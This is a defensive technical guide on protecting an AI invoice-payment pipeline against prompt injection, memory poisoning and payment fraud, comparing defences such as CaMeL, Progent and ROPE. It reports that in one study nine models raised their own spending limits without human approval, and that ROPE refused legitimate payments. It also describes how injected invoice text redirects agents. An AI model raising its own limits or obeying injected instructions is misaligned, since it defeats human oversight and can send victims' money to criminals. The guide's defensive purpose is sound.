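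The strict rule has a serious drawback, which Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) call "label creep" in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Suppose 5% of the documents in an archive are untrusted and each summary uses ten documents chosen at random. The chance that all ten are trusted is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the summaries are untrusted. If someone then summarises ten of those summaries, all based on different documents, the chance of a trusted result is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Before long, nearly everything the company's models write is untrusted, and staff will want to turn the labels off. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses the strict rule for its basic design but acknowledges that the rule may be too conservative.

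*Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) proposes a score for how much each document influenced an answer, which could help an investigator work out which document caused a bad one. Using such a score to ignore the labels of documents with little influence on a summary is riskier. Ouyang and Hou tested a rule that ignored any source with an estimated influence of 0.3 or less. An untrusted source at 0.5 passed on its label, but one at 0.2 didn't, and the hostile action went ahead. A changed account number may have very little estimated influence on a long summary.

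Repeated summarising lowers the estimate further. If the estimated influence is 0.9 at the first step and falls by 30% at each later step, it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22 by the fifth step, and the label disappears.

Siddiqui and colleagues have a better solution, which is to write the summary again without the untrusted document. Their system first produces a summary y from all ten documents, then tests whether

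U(y, ten documents) − U(y, nine documents) ≤ λ.

Here U measures how well the model can predict y from the documents it has, and λ is the loss the company will accept. If the difference is small enough, the system discards y, generates a new summary from the nine trusted documents, and labels the new summary trusted.

The new summary is safe from the invoice even if the estimate was wrong, because the model never read the invoice while writing the summary. A bad estimate can only make the summary less complete. This protection depends on the nine documents having correct labels. If one is an old summary that lost its label, the attacker's text may still end up in the new summary.

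The researchers tested the method on questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted. When the trusted article was enough to answer the question, a small Llama 2 model correctly identified this 57% of the time and a larger one 39%. In roughly a fifth of the cases where the system upgraded a label, it had dropped an article needed to answer the question. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

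If the manager wants the summary to include the printing firm's new price, the company can't simply leave out the invoice. It can instead summarize the other nine documents separately and add the price as a field with its own untrusted label. Ouyang and Hou compared using one label for the whole input with labeling each value separately. They tested both on 13 scripted actions, such as payments and emails, that mixed trusted and untrusted information. The single label blocked all 13. Separate labels kept out every value the attacker had supplied and still let 9 of the 13 actions go ahead, in some cases by substituting a value from a trusted source.

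An untrusted label matters when an agent is about to act on a document's contents. It shouldn't stop people from reading the summary or asking questions about it.

### Checking stored documents again

The company should screen a stored document again when a better detector becomes available or the document is needed for a new purpose, because passing the screen in March doesn't clear it for every later use. The provenance label shows which documents need rescreening.

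Rechecking an archive of five years of invoices, at 10,000 a month, means processing 600,000 files. Comparing each text layer with the rendered page would take about 3,300 hours of computer time at the earlier estimate of 20 seconds per file, or a week on 20 machines. Reviewing false alarms could cost far more. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of harmless files would raise about 24,000 false alarms, which would take 2,400 hours to review at six minutes each. A false positive rate of 0.06% would reduce that to about 360 alarms and 36 hours.

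Most old invoices will never come up in a search, so it usually makes more sense to recheck them on retrieval than to rescan them all whenever a new detector is available. A check on retrieval can also take into account what the document will now be used for. An invoice cleared for field extraction needs another check before an agent with access to email reads it. Memories and frequently used documents are worth rescanning as soon as a new detector is available.

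Checking what is in storage doesn't show exactly what a model will read. In the *MemoryDojo* tests, a memory system called Graphiti stored the hostile instruction in at least 98% of runs on related tasks but returned some form of it in only about a third of later tasks. In one run, the stored record contained the full instruction, but the facts the search returned left it out. Another system might instead combine harmless-looking notes into something hostile.

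Microsoft's advice on the "Summarize with AI" prompts includes searches that its security customers can run on up to 30 days of email and chat. The searches find links that open an AI assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the request. A match shows that someone received such a link, but checking whether it worked requires looking at the assistant's saved memories. Like other phrase lists, this one is better for finding known campaigns than for confirming that an archive is safe.

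### Deleting everything derived from a bad file

Suppose the company learns in October that the printing firm's March invoice was malicious. Deleting the PDF doesn't remove its chunks from the index or its account number from the supplier's record. If each item links to its sources, software can start from the PDF's hash and find everything made directly from it, then everything made from those items, and so on until it finds nothing new.

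The search has to go beyond the first set of copies, because deleting only those can leave newer ones behind. Yang and colleagues found that when an agent retrieved the hostile instruction and acted on it, it could write a new note about what it had done, and that note could contain the instruction too. With attacks refined for each memory system, the retrieved material included one of these newer copies in 37% to 63% of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved the instruction at all.

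Not every derived item needs the same treatment:

| Item | What to do |
|---|---|
| Original PDF | Move it to quarantine as evidence |
| Page images, OCR text, chunks and index entries | Delete them |
| Account number in the supplier's record | Restore the last number that someone confirmed |
| Summary of the invoice alone | Delete it |
| Summary of the invoice and nine reports | Generate it again from the nine reports |
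| Assistant's memory of the invoice | Delete it, along with later notes based on it |
| Backups | Repeat the deletions after restoring any data |

The company should also keep a record of what it deleted. In Ouyang and Hou's system, each deletion adds a log entry with the item's identifier and the reason for the deletion, and earlier entries stay in place. An attacker who gained access to the archive therefore couldn't remove evidence without leaving a trace.

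An expiry date limits how long an undetected malicious file can do harm. Tax rules may require the company to keep an invoice for years, but it can archive the PDF and remove its chunks from the assistant's index after a few months. Waiting for a hostile instruction in memory to lose influence on its own is less reliable. In Yang and colleagues' longer tests, which ran for up to 60 sessions, this happened in four of the memory systems, but in the fifth, Letta, the instruction still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

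The search for derived items finds only those whose sources the software recorded. If an agent writes a note without listing its sources, the note has no link to the invoice and no inherited label. When Ouyang and Hou tested this gap, the hostile action went ahead. They closed the gap by refusing any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded source, but this also blocked a legitimate reminder the user had saved directly. In a payment system, asking the user to confirm such reminders is worth the small inconvenience, because an unexplained note about a bank account is a good reason to stop.

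## Checking invoices and payment details against independent records

A criminal who controls the printing firm's mailbox could send the company the firm's real invoice for €4,200 with the account number changed. Like the bill in the *AutoDojo* example, this invoice contains no instruction for a detector to find, and reading it more carefully won't reveal the fraud.

The company therefore has to compare the invoice with an independent record that the sender could not have written or altered, such as the company's own purchase order. A second email from the same mailbox confirming the new account is not independent, and neither is the phone number printed on the invoice. Zikmund (2026), in *Breaking Down Silos to Stop Fraud*, tells finance staff that no firewall can stop a false invoice that looks legitimate, and that they need to verify it through a separate channel.

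### Losses from business email compromise

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest official US figures for business email compromise. Victims reported losing $3,046,598,558 in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. The averages below are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
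| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Besides altered invoices, these totals include cases such as people who wired the price of a house to a criminal posing as their lawyer.

Reported losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, were only $32 million in 2025. That figure leaves out lost business and repair costs, and some victims give no amount, so the real gap between ransomware and payment fraud losses is smaller than reported. Even so, a company that spends its whole screening budget on hostile files and embedded instructions is probably neglecting payment fraud, its most expensive risk.

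Banks can sometimes freeze or recall a fraudulent payment after it has been sent, but most companies can't count on this. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion from 3,900 fraud incidents of various kinds and froze 58% of it. In one case, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to a criminal's account. The receiving bank already knew about the account from a fraud the month before, and the city's bank recalled the transfer.

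### A changed action and a changed value

An attack can change which action an agent takes, or only a value within the right action. For example, a malicious invoice could make the agent email the supplier list to an outsider, which is the wrong action. It could also let the agent pay the invoice, as the company wanted, but change the payee to a criminal's account or alter the amount.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the agent to test eight defences against attacks that switch the agent's action and attacks that change a value. Progent and MELON, two defences that monitor what an agent does, reduced the first kind to almost nothing but made no significant difference to the second. A check on whether the agent may use the payment tool will pass in both the honest and the fraudulent case. *AttriGuard* (2026) notes that removing tools doesn't help either when the attack needs only the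 tools that the task needs.

Defences that track where values came from, such as CaMeL and ROPE, can block the false account number, but rules of this kind can also prevent agents from completing ordinary tasks. With *SPA*, which also uses such a rule, agents completed 53.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with the rule off and 29.0% with it on, mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on outside information.

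An invoice pipeline can take the important values from independent records instead of the invoice. The account number can come from the company's own list of suppliers and the price from the purchase order. The invoice then starts the payment process and supplies figures to compare, but it doesn't determine where the money goes.

### The Zscaler test

Tests by Zscaler, which Mascellino covered in July 2026, give some idea of how much a genuine record helps a model. Zscaler's report describes an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, running in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. The agent visited a fraudulent page that Zscaler had found on the live web, which claimed that a programmer needed a $3 licence to fix an error. Of 26 models, 4 made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The page also contained embedded instructions,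 so the result doesn't show whether those or the false claim persuaded the models.

In a second test, Zscaler had the same 26 models identify which websites belonged to DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 accepted a fake site when given it among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake when given it alone. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, no model accepted the fake.

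This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because there were only two mistakes to prevent and Zscaler doesn't report how often it ran each model. Still, it's plausible that the genuine site helps, because a model can look for differences between the two sites instead of relying on how convincing the fake looks, which the criminal controls. Account numbers are even easier to compare, because ordinary software can check for an exact match, and persuasive text on the invoice can't change the result.

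### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

The three-way match, an accounting check that long predates language models, compares an invoice with its purchase order and the company's record of what arrived. This check belongs after field extraction, which supplies the figures to compare, and before the pipeline prepares a payment.

Suppose the company ordered 6,000 brochures from the printing firm. Leaving out tax, the three records might look like this:

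| | Purchase order | Delivery record | Invoice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brochures | 6,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Price each | €0.70 | | €0.70 |
| Total | €4,200 | | €4,200 |

The invoice matches the order, but 1,000 brochures never arrived, so the company owes only €3,500 for now. Comparing the records would also catch a charge for brochures that nobody ordered, even if it were on a hidden line that only the extraction model could read.

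The purchase order, the record of goods received and the invoice have to be independent of each other. Someone in the warehouse should count the boxes instead of copying the quantity from the supplier's delivery note. The software also needs a reliable way to find the right order. If a model picks the order whose total is closest to the invoice's, matching totals prove very little.

An invoice can match the same order twice unless the software marks the order as billed. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters* (2023) cites industry experts who estimate that duplicates make up 0.8% to 2% of an organisation's total payments. Many of these are honest mistakes. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Payment diversion fraud* (2026), guidance for finance staff in Britain's health service, treats software that finds duplicates as a standard control. It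 also recommends comparing charges with the contract and looking for added "handling" or "administration" fees.

A three-way match misses the fraud described at the start of this section because the brochures, the price and the total are all genuine, and purchase orders and delivery records don't normally include the supplier's bank account.

Matching is also weaker for services, because staff can't count them on delivery as they can goods. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Invoice and mandate fraud* (2022) describes a small construction company that accidentally billed a hospital twice for one charge while building a new wing. The hospital paid without asking questions, and the company then began exaggerating amounts and billing for work it hadn't finished. Staff looked closely at the claims only when the project was 20% over budget. The supplier, the bank account and the contract were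 all real, so someone needed to inspect the building to check the claims.

### A supplier register that invoices cannot change

A supplier register, often called a vendor master file in accounting, holds each supplier's name, contact details and bank account. The pipeline should take the account number for every payment from this register and use the number on the invoice only for comparison. It can compare the two as soon as field extraction finishes, and it holds the invoice if they differ. The model that reads invoices must not have permission to edit the register, because a false invoice could then cause the model to change the record used to check it.

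If the company ignored the account number on the invoice and always paid the registered account, it would defeat the criminal but miss a warning that someone may control the printing firm's mailbox. It would also keep paying the old account of a supplier that really had changed accounts.

Many mismatches will be OCR errors, but a misread digit can't send money to the wrong place when the payment uses the registered number.

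Checking an invoice against the supplier register doesn't help if the false account is already in the register. A criminal can try to get one added by posing as a new supplier, so the Washington State Auditor's Office recommends checking a new supplier's tax number and business registration before adding it. The office also advises clearing out duplicate and unused records at least once a year. Criminals can exploit a forgotten supplier's record because the company doesn't expect to hear from that supplier, and the supplier isn't expecting a payment.

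Nor does the register detect a real supplier that charges too much, which is why the company needs the three-way match as well.

### A call to a known number

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company needs a safe way to update the register. Before anyone alters the bank details, an employee should phone the supplier on a number the company already has. Staff start preparing the payment only after the call has settled whether the change is genuine.

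The NHS Counter Fraud Authority also advises staff to check that the phone number on file hasn't changed recently. A criminal may ask to change the contact details first and the bank account a few weeks later, so that staff who call the number on file reach the criminal. Staff can compare the number with the one on the supplier's official website. If software looks up the number, it should take it from the register, never from the message requesting the change.

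A call from the supplier isn't an adequate substitute for checking independent records. CBS News reported that a fraudster asked Baltimore's finance department to switch a supplier's payments to a new bank. The request came with a letter and a voided cheque, and a person claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer phoned to discuss it. Two days later the city sent $376,213.10. A bank had flagged and returned an earlier transfer in the same fraud. Only $38,730.15, about a tenth of the payment, was left in the criminal's frozen account.

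Cloned voices make incoming calls even less reliable. The FBI linked more than $30 million of the 2025 losses from business email compromise to AI-generated emails and voice cloning, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 1% of the total, and probably an undercount, because victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI. If the company instead calls a number it already trusts, a criminal who can imitate the voice also has to be the one who answers.

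When the risk justifies it, the NHS guidance suggests asking the supplier to confirm the amounts and dates of its last three transactions. This would stop some impostors, but a criminal who has been reading the supplier's email may know the answers.

Banks can provide another independent record. In Britain, Confirmation of Payee checks whether the name on an account matches the intended payee. A similar comparison exposed a later fraud in Baltimore. The Baltimore Banner reported that the receiving bank flagged a payment because the account holder's name didn't match the company the city meant to pay. City employees hadn't broken any policy, and the person who requested the change had submitted all the required documents. The policy evidently relied too much on the requester's documents, which were also untrusted input.

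Calls take little time if the company makes them only when payment details change. Twenty 15-minute calls a month would take five hours. The more likely problem is that a busy clerk skips the call, especially when the message is urgent and arrives at the end of the financial year. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority suggests testing for this by sending the finance team a fictitious request.

Even a properly made call can fail if a dishonest employee at the supplier answers it. A call also can't expose a fraudulent supplier, since the supplier will confirm its own account number.

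### Amount limits

With a payment limit, any payment above a set amount gets extra review. GFOA's *Bank Account Fraud Prevention*, guidance from an association of public finance officers in North America, recommends this for cheques. The same rule works for electronic payments. The limit should be applied after the payment is prepared, when the final amount is known.

With a limit of €5,000, the printing firm's invoice would go through without extra review. Someone who knows or guesses the limit can send ten false invoices for €4,200 each and collect €42,000. Adding up the payments to each account over a month would catch this, but it would miss a single small fraud. The $3 payment in the Zscaler test would fall under almost any limit. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the price may have been deliberately low to stay within the spending limits that companies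 set for agents.

Limits work better against large frauds. The average loss of $123,000 per complaint suggests that many payments would have exceeded a sensible limit, although one complaint can cover several payments. Reviewing a payment above the limit is useful only if the reviewer checks the register and the purchase order, because a manager who just rereads the invoice will see the same false account number as the clerk.

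The review limit also has to be up to date. *TRACE* (2026) describes an example in which an agent checked a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The firm was an approved supplier with a low risk rating, and the amount matched an approved purchase order, so the agent considered the match complete. But the agent was following an outdated written procedure, which applied the standard process to invoices under $50,000. Company policy now required procurement to review any invoice over $25,000. A field in the supplier's record showed that its invoices needed this review, and a field in the order's record showed that procurement approval was still pending. The agent retrieved both records but ignored these fields because its procedure didn't tell it to check them.

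In this example, the agent reached the wrong result even though the records were independent. It is safer to have ordinary software apply the limit from one current policy setting and block any payment that lacks a required approval than to rely on a model's reading of an old manual.

### Separating entry from approval

The person or program that enters a payment shouldn't be the one that approves it. GFOA recommends that one party initiate each electronic payment and another release it. Zikmund extends this separation to the supplier register, so that nobody who creates or edits a supplier's record can also approve or release payments. Otherwise one employee, or one hijacked account, could invent a supplier and pay it.

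Approval should be the last check before the money is sent, after the pipeline has finalized the payee and the amount. If either value changes afterwards, the payment should need a new approval.

Giving the two jobs to two AI agents doesn't necessarily separate them, because agents that share a model and the same extracted fields tend to make the same mistakes. The approver, whether a person or a program, should get the account number directly from the register and the quantities from the order and delivery records. A human approver should also see the page image, since the first agent's summary may repeat its mistake.

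Separation of duties does little when two employees work together, or when the approver trusts whatever the first person entered. The 2022 NHS guidance describes a payment of £31,960 to a contractor who hadn't worked for the department in over a year. The invoice had different bank details from the contractor's earlier ones, and investigators linked the payments and the user profiles behind the change to two employees. One of them said he had been testing a new banking system with his own account details. Further checks found another £25,000 in payments to the same account, and he went to prison.

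Comparing records after payment can catch some of these cases. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Beware of employee fraud in the digital payment age* points out that the accounts may list the right supplier even though the money went to someone else. It recommends comparing the account numbers in the bank's payment records with those in the register. A mismatch may mean that an employee changed the number on its way to the bank. If the employee changed the register itself, the numbers will match, so someone also has to review changes to the register for evidence that the supplier asked for them. The first payment will usually have gone by then, but the company may be able to prevent the next one.

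### What a signed payment order proves

Once a payment order is approved, a digital signature can protect it from changes. Software calculates the signature from the order's exact contents and a secret key. If someone alters the payee or the amount, the signature no longer matches and the payment system can reject the order.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed orders, called mandates, for purchases that agents make on behalf of users. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent that followed the protocol and gave it product information containing an embedded instruction. The agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials with the instruction and in none of ten without it. The mandates were still cryptographically valid. The test used one shopping request and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it can't show how often a current agent would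 make this mistake. But whichever model is used, the signature proves only that nobody altered the order after signing, and the reasoning behind the order may still be unsound.

If the company signs an order to pay €4,200 to the criminal's account, the signature will protect the criminal's account number from being changed before the order reaches the bank. The company should therefore sign only after it has taken the account number from the register, matched the invoice and approved the payment.

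## Limiting what an agent may do after reading a document

The last check happens when an agent tries to use a tool, such as one that prepares or releases a payment. Detectors have already assessed whether the invoice's text looks hostile. This check determines who authorised the action and where each value in the tool call came from. If the printing firm's invoice leads the agent to try to email the supplier list to an outsider, the check can block the email because nobody at the company asked for it, however harmless the invoice looked.

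### The privilege rule

The simplest basis for this check is the rule, which David C quotes from Willison and Bista, that a model should have only the privileges of whoever supplied the text it is reading. The printing firm is entitled to send an invoice and ask for money, but not to edit the supplier register or see what other printers charge. A model that has just read the firm's invoice may therefore only fill in the fields of a draft, as claims made by the firm.

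An ordinary invoice agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' files and also prepares payments. The company has to divide the job so that no part of the system that reads the invoice can also pay it. Better instructions to the model won't fix the problem. But the payment step needs the amount on the invoice, so some information has to pass between the two steps, and the hard part of the design is deciding what to allow through.

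The rule also applies to what the model may read. If the model has rival printers' prices in its input while it reads the invoice, an embedded instruction could make it copy those prices into the payment reference, which the invoicing firm will see on its bank statement. The model should receive the invoice and no confidential material from anyone else.

### Simple arrangements

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build agents so that untrusted text, once a model has read it, cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so each design gives up some flexibility.

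The most restrictive design is the action selector. The model turns a request into one of a few prepared actions and never receives the results. A clerk could type "chase the brochure order" and the model would pick a standard reminder email. Because the model never reads documents, they can't manipulate it, but it also can't process invoices.

A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If asked to send today's schedule to a manager, it plans to read the calendar and write one email to the manager's address. A hostile calendar entry can change the email's text, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient. This approach protects an invoice agent less well. If the plan is to read the invoice and then prepare a payment, a hostile invoice could still supply the payee.

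Another arrangement gives each file to a separate model with no tools. For example, an assistant may have to find this month's invoices and email them to accounting. Each model answers only yes or no to whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same with a real invoice. The hostile file can't affect how the assistant treats the other files.

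The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is closer to what an invoice pipeline needs. One model has tools but never receives untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text, and software stores its answer under a name such as $ACCOUNT. The first model can request a payment to $ACCOUNT without access to its contents, and the software inserts the account number when the call runs. An instruction in the invoice therefore never reaches the model with the payment tool, but the pattern doesn't check whether $ACCOUNT is the right account.

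### CaMeL on the printing firm's invoice

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds that check. The planning model writes a short program, and the software that runs it records where every value came from.

Suppose a clerk types "Pay today's invoice from the printing firm". The planning model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. In simplified form, it might write:

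```
invoice = mailbox.find("printing firm", today)
fields  = read(invoice, "invoice number, amount, account")
account = register.account("printing firm")
prepare_payment(account, fields.amount, fields.number)
```

The second line calls the reading model. In *SPA*, a related design, software gives such a model only the planner's question and the inputs, and requires it to reply with a single data object in a fixed format. This keeps a paragraph of instructions out of the amount field, but it doesn't stop the model from returning the criminal's account number instead of the firm's, because both have the same format.

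Before the last line runs, the software compares each value's origin with the company's policy. One reasonable policy would treat this payment as follows:

| Value | Origin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | Supplier register, looked up by the name in the clerk's request | Allow |
| Amount | Invoice, through the reading model | Allow if it matches the purchase order |
| Invoice number | Invoice, through the reading model | Allow, since it only labels the payment |

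The three tricks in the criminal's invoice now achieve very little. The hidden text "approve at once" can reach only the reading model, which has no tool for approving anything. The request for the supplier list fails because the program has no step that sends email. The reading model may return the criminal's account number, but the program doesn't use it. If the planning model had written `fields.account` in the last line by mistake, the record would show that the number came from the invoice, and the policy would block the payment.

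Values that the agent calculates need a rule too. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives each value a set of sources O and a trust level τ. Combining two values produces

sources = O₁ ∪ O₂, trust = min(τ₁, τ₂).

If the agent multiplies a price of €0.70 from the purchase order by a quantity of 6,000 from the invoice, the resulting €4,200 comes from both documents but should be trusted only as much as the invoice. Only an explicit check, not further calculation, can raise that level of trust, and only for a stated use.

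### What CaMeL costs

In the *AutoDojo* tests described earlier, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but more than halved the number of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents have to change their plans as they work. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models. No attack succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to redirect. The researchers were also comparing CaMeL with their own system.

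*Twin Agent* (2026) suggests why a design like CaMeL has trouble with such tasks. A plan written before the agent reads anything can't use information the agent finds along the way, a serious handicap in long jobs such as programming. Some designs pass a restricted version of the untrusted information back to the planning model, but it is hard to pass enough for the task without making attacks possible again. This limitation may not fully explain CaMeL's trouble, because CaMeL also failed the 22 AgentDyn tasks in which the user had specified the action and every detail. The way the testers set up CaMeL may have contributed.

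These scores probably exaggerate how much an invoice department would lose. The steps are the same for nearly every invoice, so a developer can write the four-line program once, have a colleague review it, and do without a planning model. The pipeline would then lose only the payments that the policy blocks.

### Limiting tools with Progent

Progent lets the agent plan as it goes but checks each tool call against a list of rules. The rules specify which tools the agent may use and what values it may give them, for example "prepare payments of up to €5,000". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

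In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the initial rules for what the agent may do, based on the user's request, and proposes changes after each tool result. That model reads untrusted text, so an attacker could manipulate it too. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, therefore compares the new rules with the old ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but any change that adds one needs approval.

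In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Her email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs someone to approve permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if this leads the rule-writing model to propose permission to send email, the solver identifies the permission as new, and the approver can refuse it.

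With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Those tests approved every new permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed new permissions on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed a decision.

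Wang and colleagues' tests of value-changing attacks showed that Progent is less useful against a changed account number. Its design helps explain why. Suppose the rules allow payments to any account. After the agent reads the criminal's invoice, the rule-writing model might restrict payments to the account printed on it. Because this change only narrows permissions, the solver would accept it automatically, even though the one remaining payee is the criminal. The old rule already allowed that payment, so the restriction adds no new danger, but it doesn't add protection either. The company has to write the payee rule itself and limit payments to accounts in the supplier register.

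### Checking origins with ROPE

ROPE also lets the agent plan freely, but checks where sensitive values came from. Developers first list every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with the values that could do harm if an attacker chose them, such as a payee or an email recipient. Each of these gets a default rule. Before each task, a model called the router adjusts the rules to suit it. The router receives the user's request and trusted account details, but no outside content.

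ROPE's rules can accept values from three kinds of source:

- the user's request and identity
- content from an authenticated sender whom the user named
- the user's own protected records, such as a log of past orders

When the agent makes a call, ordinary software allows it only if

vₚ ∈ Aₚ for every sensitive value p,

where vₚ is the value the agent proposes and Aₚ is the set of values its rule accepts. For most sensitive values, such as a payee, the value has to appear whole in an accepted source. If a trusted message mentions notevil.com, for example, that doesn't clear evil.com.

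The software never interprets untrusted text, so rewording an invoice can't change the software's decision about a particular account number. Ma and colleagues prove this, assuming the platform's records of who sent what are accurate. Their guarantee that no payee comes only from an attacker's text also requires that attackers can't write to the protected records and the list of sensitive values is complete.

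The table shows their AgentDyn results under a fixed attack. "Useful work" is again the share of tasks completed when nobody is attacking.

| Model | Useful work: no defence | CaMeL | Progent | ROPE | Attack success: no defence | Progent | ROPE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 14.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
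| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 17.1% | 0.2% |

ROPE did best overall, though its developers ran the comparison and all four models are old. In the *AutoDojo* tests, run by several of the same researchers, GPT-4o-mini completed four more of the 60 tasks with ROPE than it did here, so small gaps in this table don't mean much. The gap between ROPE and Progent is far too large to be explained by such differences between tests.

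Adjusting the rules to each request accounts for much of ROPE's advantage. When every sensitive value had to come from the request itself, GPT-4o-mini completed only 18.3% of tasks. Accepting any value found in the agent's environment raised that to 35.0% but let 30.6% of attacks succeed. The adjustment depends on a capable router, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in the main results. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, attack success rose to 5.8% because that model relaxed many more rules. Forbidding it to relax any cut attack success to zero but also lowered task completion from 23.3% to 18.3%. A company that processes only invoices can avoid this problem by setting the rules by hand.

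The payee should come only from the company's own register. ROPE assumes that an attacker can't forge an authenticated sender, but a criminal who has taken over the printing firm's mailbox doesn't need to, because an email from that mailbox passes every test of its origin. If the payee rule accepts account numbers from a supplier the clerk has named, it could accept the criminal's number.

### "Pay the attached bill"

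One of the AgentDyn tasks asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. Even when the agent does everything correctly and there is no attack, ROPE refuses the payment because the payee's account number appears only in the bill, which an attacker could have written. Refusals like this caused most of the failures on attack-free tasks that the researchers could trace to ROPE. Of 96 such tasks that failed after ROPE refused a call, 83 needed a value found only in text that an attacker could have written.

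Even a better origin check couldn't distinguish the real account number from a criminal's replacement, because both would come from the bill. Any rule based on origin would accept both or reject both. The rule can be relaxed for a particular task, but 7 of the 51 successful fixed attacks on ROPE got through because the user had let untrusted text alone determine a sensitive value.

When a user says "pay the attached bill", the software therefore has to block the payment or pass the decision to a check that uses information from outside the bill. For a known supplier, it can take the payee from the register and only the amount from the bill. A new supplier isn't in the register, so the payment has to wait until someone has verified the account as described in the previous section. A refusal means only that the company doesn't yet have an independent source for the payee, though staff who see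 many refusals may be tempted to loosen the rule.

Users can prevent some refusals by giving more specific instructions. For example, "Pay the electricity company at the account we used last month" directs the agent to the payer's own records, which an origin check can accept as the source of the account number.

### What an approver needs to see

When software can't determine whether a payment is right, most designs refer the decision to a person. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor request approval before writing files or running commands, but that researchers have published little about how this should work.

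The approver needs to see the exact action and values, which ordinary software should take from the tool call. A message written by the agent, such as "Pay the printing firm's invoice for €4,200?", would read the same whichever account the money was going to. A useful request shows the payee's name, the account number and the amount, along with the source of each and any difference from the register or purchase order.

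Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent can hide data in an outgoing email using characters that don't show on the screen, so even a careful reader who sees the whole email could miss it. They also warn against skipping approval for actions that seem safe, such as emailing a colleague. An invoice containing malicious instructions could make the agent email that colleague a request to approve something dangerous.

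The same researchers consider tired or overloaded approvers a risk. A manager who has to approve 10,000 invoices a month, at one minute each, would spend 167 hours on them, about a full-time job, and would probably stop reading closely after the first few hundred harmless ones. If the software asks only about the 200 payments it can't match to the company's records, the manager can spend five minutes on each and finish in under 17 hours.

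### An approval channel the agent can't use

Requiring human approval offers no protection if the agent can supply the approval itself. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) gave ten models invoices to pay and access to the inbox used for approvals. Nine of the models raised their own spending limit without human approval in at least one run, with no attacker involved.

The researchers then prove that an approval system can't be secure if everything the person sees and sends passes through the computer the agent runs on. They assume the worst case, in which the agent controls that computer. The agent can then see whatever the person sees and send whatever the person would send, so a payment service can't tell the two apart. Any system that accepts every genuine approval will therefore also accept some forged ones, whether it uses passwords, emailed codes or a button on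 the screen.

The approval therefore has to pass through a device outside the agent's control. According to the proof, this device must either show the person something the agent can't read or receive something from the person that the agent can't forge. It needs an equivalent connection to the payment service. In practice, the device has to prove that its secret signing key was created inside it. Otherwise the agent could register its own key and pose as the device. The researchers conclude that common methods such as authenticator apps don't meet these requirements.

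Phones can meet these requirements. The researchers built a prototype, Countersign, which uses the secure key storage in Android phones and iPhones and requires a button press, fingerprint check or face check. Its core has only about 800 lines of code for the server and 150 for each phone app. For the printing firm's invoice, the payment service would send the payee and amount to the finance manager's phone. Once the manager approved them there, the phone would sign those exact values, and the service would pay only what the phone had signed. The payment service has to support this, so a company can't add it to a bank's existing system on its own.

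Breckenridge and colleagues do not address how the device displays a request or whether the person really considers it. Their method proves that a human gave approval, but a hurried manager can still approve a payment to a criminal's account.

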